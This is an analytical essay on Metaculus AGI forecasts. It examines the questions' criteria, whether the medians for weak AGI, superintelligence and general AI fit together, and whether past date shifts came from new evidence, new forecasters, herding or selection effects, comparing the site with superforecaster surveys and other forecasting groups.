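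The difference matters more now that people are starting to declare that AGI is here. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether the model met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A forecaster who agreed with Brockman would enter a date in 2026 if they ignored the question's criteria, but might still enter 2030 if they followed them, because the criteria require a robot. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* suggests that the general AI question could also resolve before AGI arrives. Its traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not consider the system that resolves the question to be AGI, though the market is tiny and depends on one person's opinion.

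Another way to investigate is to check whether Metaculus' dates fit together, using the companion question about the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus had these medians:

- weak AI: 3 September 2027
- from weak AGI to superintelligence: 28.1 months
- general AI: 8 November 2030

Adding the first two figures gives early January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median for general AI. Taken literally, these forecasts imply that an AI far better than people would arrive before one that could hold a two-hour conversation and build a model car.

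The mismatch was larger in March 2023, when Christopher King made the same calculation in a comment on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023). The predicted gap to superintelligence was then 42.6 months, which put superintelligence about four years before general AI. In the autumn of 2025, the Metaculus figures put it about three years before.

When another commenter attributed the mismatch to a "difference in criteria", King replied that a superintelligence should be able to pass the general AI tests, so it shouldn't arrive first. That seems right about ability, but the general AI question also requires a robot with suitable hands and somebody to stage the tests. A superintelligence could therefore exist for some months before anyone tested it. The questions also have different forecasters. By October, 357 people had forecast the gap, compared with about 1,800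 for weak AI and 1,900 for general AI, and those who answer a question about superintelligence may expect faster progress than the rest.

The sum can also mislead because medians don't generally add up. Suppose two waiting times are independent and each is equally likely to be one, two or six years. Each has a median of two years, and those medians add up to four. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and their median is seven, because five of the nine include at least one six-year wait.

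The Metaculus forecasts are lopsided in the same way. The middle half of the forecast for the gap to superintelligence ran from 8 to 117 months, and the middle half for weak AI extended much further after the median than before it. If the two waits were independent, a rough calculation from these ranges would put the median for superintelligence at around 2032, well after general AI. If instead an earlier arrival of weak AI always meant a shorter gap to superintelligence, the medians would add up, and the date would be January 2030 after all. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so the October figures don't show that forecasters ignored the criteria. A better test would compare the answers of people who had forecast all three questions.

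## Why the date moved: evidence, new forecasters or imitation

The Metaculus dates have moved by years, and sometimes decades, in both directions. The table gives each question's median on the day someone saw or quoted the page, with the middle half in brackets where known. The spring 2022 figures come from an article written a year later.

| Date | General AI | Weak AI | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
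| Early 2020 | | 2050 | about 20 | The Decoder |
| August and November 2020 | | 2032 | | comments on Leong |
| October 2021 | | 2047 | | comments on Leong |
| Spring 2022 | mid-2057 | October 2042 | | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | | 2036 | 354 weak | Leong |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 2028 | | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
| November 2022 | 2040 | | 315 general | Roser |
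| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | January 2026 | 747 weak | The Decoder |
| May 2024 | 2032 | | | *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* |
| 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) | | 1,499 general | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | | 2 May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | 1,663 weak | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | 17 October 2027 | 1,800 general, 1,700 weak | Metaculus |
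| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | | 1,800 general | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | 1,900 general, 1,700 weak | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 1,900 general, 1,800 weak | Metaculus |
| 6 December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | | 1,900 general | Metaculus |

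Most of the movement in the general AI date came between spring 2022 and spring 2023, when the median fell by almost 26 years. Every later median in the table lies between 2030 and 2033. The latest predicted date is only eleven days later than the one recorded in February 2025, although AI improved greatly between the two forecasts.

The date could have moved earlier because forecasters learned something from new AI systems, because people who expected AGI sooner joined the question without anyone changing their mind (a composition effect), or because forecasters copied the crowd (herding). People who cite the earlier date as a warning usually assume the first explanation, but all three could have happened at once.

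### New systems

The timing fits fairly well with forecasters learning from new evidence. In the first week of April 2022, Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. By 12 April the median for the weak AI question had dropped to 2036, which Leong attributed to recent papers. In May DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm. This is close to the "unified" system both questions require. ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023.

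Most of the fall came before ChatGPT was released. The median for the general question dropped about 17 years by the end of October 2022 and about eight more by the following spring. For the weak question, about 14 of the 17 years came before ChatGPT. So public excitement about chatbots can't be the main cause, though excitement among people who read AI papers could be.

Timing alone doesn't show cause. Companies released so many notable systems in 2022 that almost any drop that year would have come soon after one of them. The writer Gwern Branwen, commenting on Leong's 2023 post, thought that the general date had started moving earlier in about December 2021, after drifting later all year. If he was right, PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato came out too late to explain the change. Another commenter thought the data were too noisy to identify the month.

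The earlier rise is harder to explain as forecasters learning from evidence. The weak median went from 2032 in late 2020 to 2047 in October 2021, even though Branwen remembered 2021 as a year of strong results for the idea that bigger models keep getting better. One commenter on Leong's 2022 post wondered whether people had expected GPT-4 and lost confidence when it didn't appear. Its absence was some evidence for a later date, but fifteen years seems a large shift in response.

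### New forecasters

In the month before 12 April 2022, the number of forecasters on the weak question rose from 284 to 354. The economist Basil Halperin pointed this out under Leong's post and asked whether existing forecasters had moved their dates or new ones had joined with earlier dates. Another commenter counted about 60 new forecasters in the previous few days and suspected they had come because of alarm on the forum LessWrong and a mention on a popular blog.

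Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so newcomers can have influence far out of proportion to their number. If the 70 newcomers were the last 70 people to forecast, today's formula would give them about 87% of the total weight, although they made up a fifth of the forecasters. This is an upper bound, because existing users also update their forecasts, and each one who updated after a newcomer would have reduced that newcomer's weight.

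It also assumes that Metaculus used the same formula then, which is likely but not certain. In 2021, *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* described weighting by recency, and in April 2022 forum users quoted the same √N rule of thumb that Metaculus gives now.

The newcomers could have caused the drop without holding extreme views. Suppose the earlier forecasters together gave weak AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2042, and Metaculus averaged their curve with the newcomers' curve. The newcomers could then have moved the median from 2042 to 2036 by giving a 51% chance of arrival by 2036 if they had 87% of the weight, or a 60% chance if they had half.

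New forecasters don't always make the date earlier. Between February and October 2025, about 300 people joined the general AI question, and its median date became more than three years later. Under the weighting formula, those 300 could have held over 95% of the weight, so they could account for the whole change. If they did, they were less excited about AI than the existing forecasters.

New forecasters could have moved the date even when the forecaster count looked steady. Metaculus showed 1,900 forecasters in both June and December 2026, while the predicted date moved almost three years earlier. Metaculus rounds the count, so nearly a hundred people could have joined without changing it. Under its weighting formula, those newcomers could hold up to about 70% of the weight in the Community Prediction.

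To settle this, someone would have to take everyone who had forecast before a given day and check how their own dates changed afterwards. *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus* did a related analysis, recomputing the site's crowd forecasts with one user left out at a time. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis of either AGI question.

Forecasts from a group with stable membership can help show whether people changed their minds. In late 2022, the forecasting team Samotsvety gave a 32% chance that AGI would arrive within 20 years. In January 2023, nearly the same people gave an average date of 2041 for a 50% chance. The team said it had thought more about the question and spent a lot of time using the latest systems. So some forecasters changed their minds in this period, though the second forecast came from only eight people and the two may have defined AGI slightly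 differently.

### Copying the crowd

Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast on new questions to reduce the risk of imitation, according to its FAQ. The hidden period on the AGI questions ended long ago, and forecasters may wait years for any reward for thinking independently.

Copying the current median doesn't move it. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* argues that copying makes the crowd slower to respond to news, because people who copy forecasts on many questions seldom come back to update them. Copying is therefore a poor explanation for how a large fall in the median starts.

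Imitation could make a move to an earlier date last. If 44 enthusiasts with early dates join 1,856 original forecasters, the original forecasters' share of the weight drops to about 60%. If 44 more people then copy the new median, that share drops to 36%, so the enthusiasts' shift is harder to undo even though the copiers added no information.

*How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, from Rethink Priorities, has the most direct test of herding on Metaculus, using 626 resolved yes-or-no questions. If later forecasters stayed close to the crowd, individual forecasts should bunch together as more people joined. But the range containing the middle half of the forecasts barely narrowed, from about 22 percentage points after four forecasters to 21 after 32. The crowd's median also kept moving, by about seven points on average as the number of forecasters went from 16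 to 32.

That is mildly reassuring, but the study left out questions lasting more than a year. It could rule out a rate of copying that grew with the size of the crowd, but not a constant rate. There seems to be no direct test for copying on long-range date questions, including the two about AGI, where forecasters are probably more tempted to copy.

Forecasters who see each other's reasoning don't necessarily converge. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a 2022 tournament in which people discussed their forecasts in teams. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI specialists grew by 35%. There were only nine specialists, however. The superforecasters' dates may also have converged simply because they persuaded one another.

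### The trend line that pointed to 2025

By March 2023, a user called Gabe M had fitted a straight line to the general AI question's history in the comments on Leong's post. On average, the predicted date had moved 5.5 years earlier per year. If that continued, the predicted date would match the current date on 9 October 2025. A second line, fitted only to forecasts since the start of 2022, moved 16 years earlier per year and put the match on 31 October 2023.

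Neither prediction came true, since the median on 30 October 2025 was June 2033. The first line fit poorly even when it was new, because it implied a median of about 2040 for March 2023, when the actual median was already in the early 2030s. Another commenter had objected that the choice of model can determine the answer, and that the data could equally show one steep drop in early 2022 followed by a fairly flat stretch, a description that has held up much better.

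The extrapolation also raises the question of whether the crowd had been making a predictable mistake. Forecasters who expect to give a higher probability next month should give it now. In general, for an event by a fixed date,

today's probability = the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is

Suppose someone gives general AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. They think there is a one-in-four chance that a new model next month will lead them to raise their forecast to 60%, and that otherwise they will lower it to 20%. The average is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. The forecast is three times as likely to fall as to rise, but a rise would be three times as large, so the expected change is zero.

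A median date can move later simply because time passes and nothing happens, but that cannot explain a date that predictably moves 5.5 years earlier every year. If forecasters could have known in 2022 that the fall would continue, they should have moved the median to the early 2030s immediately.

An anonymous user replied to that argument in the same comments that people who had used the unreleased systems might have known what was coming, but to everyone else AGI news had sounded as breathless as cryptocurrency scams. The user said it became clear that GPT-4 worked only when the public could try it. On this view, each drop was a response to real news, even if insiders could have predicted it.

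We can't tell who is right from one series. If general AI arrives in 2030, the crowd's probability of arrival by the end of that year will have to rise from its 2022 level to 100%, and in hindsight the crowd will seem to have been consistently slow to update. But a well-calibrated crowd would see the same rise on about one in ten of the questions to which it had assigned 10%, and a fall to zero on the rest. We would need many resolved long-range questions to detect a predictable drift. The general AI date has also moved both earlier and later since 2023, which doesn't suggest that the drift continued.

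### Whether Metaculus attracts people who expect AGI soon

People choose whether to forecast on a question about AGI, and those who find the subject exciting are more likely to do so. Metaculus' FAQ lists AI and effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, among the site's main subjects. Aguirre, who opened the weak question, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI safety. The AGI questions also attract unusually many forecasters. Rethink Priorities found that the typical range question from 2019 and 2020 had 38 forecasters. The general AI question has 1,900, which can't be only because it has been open for longer.

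If the mix of forecasters stayed the same, this selection effect would make every date too early but wouldn't cause the date to move. Comparing Metaculus with groups that didn't form around AI is one way to estimate the size of the effect.

The forecast whose definition most closely matches Metaculus's is from October 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that just over 30 superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for a system that could pass four tests. These were nearly the same tests as in Metaculus's general AI question, but with Montezuma's Revenge in place of the model car. The Metaculus median on the same day was 2040, 20 years earlier, even though its question was probably harder. According to 80,000 Hours, the superforecasters' 25% date was 2048. The nine AI specialists gave a median of 2046, much closer to Metaculus.

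Samotsvety's forecasters also had excellent records, but their average three months later, 2041, was nearly the same as the Metaculus date. Individual medians ran from 2034 to 2060. The forecasters defined AGI by a Turing test alone and tried to forecast what the test was meant to capture. The team warned that members who considered AI important might have been keener to take part, and that the forecasters might have heard a biased selection of arguments.

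Among people with good track records, those who followed AI closely gave earlier dates. Their greater knowledge of AI could explain this, but so could bias, since some of them started following AI because they already expected AGI soon.

The gap was still there in 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, which defined AGI differently from Metaculus, the median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The Metaculus median in June was February 2033, and even the experts' 25% date, 2039, was six years later than that.

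Superforecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress before, as Todd's comparison showed. Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. This is a good reason not to assume that the 2047 date is unbiased and the Metaculus date is biased.

It doesn't show that the Metaculus date is right, though. A study published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that users in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in measures of published research.

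Superforecasters are also no longer more sceptical than experts on every question. In the 2026 survey, they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' date, and their AGI date was three years earlier than the experts'. Their AGI date still differs from Metaculus's by well over a decade.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Named forecasters are useful here because a change in one forecaster's date can't be the result of different people joining. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes regular updates, and its forecasts moved in much the same pattern as Metaculus's.

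In December 2025, after the Metaculus date had moved later, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. This was in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. In mid-2026 the group reported slightly earlier dates, and its update of 10 November 2026 was titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". By then the Metaculus date had also moved sharply earlier.

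These changes are easy to exaggerate. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* summarises the group's complaint that newspapers had compared its old modes with its new medians. The mode is the most likely year, and the median comes later when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. The medians of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the group's forecasters, had moved only gradually.

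The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed the same 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025 and spring 2026. They estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Over a similar period, the Metaculus date for weak AI moved more than a year later. This suggests that the delay on Metaculus didn't reflect a general loss of confidence in AI, although the panel estimated AI's impact rather than an arrival date.

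New evidence is the most likely main cause of the move from February 2033 to November 2030, between June and October 2026. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and published its computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, decades before most AI researchers had expected one. Forecasters are unlikely to have ignored this. The agreement with the AI Futures Project is weaker evidence than it seems, because the group may have influenced Metaculus forecasters. On 6 December the Metaculus page for the general AI question listed the group's November update among the top key factors, so anyone could see the update's title before entering a date.
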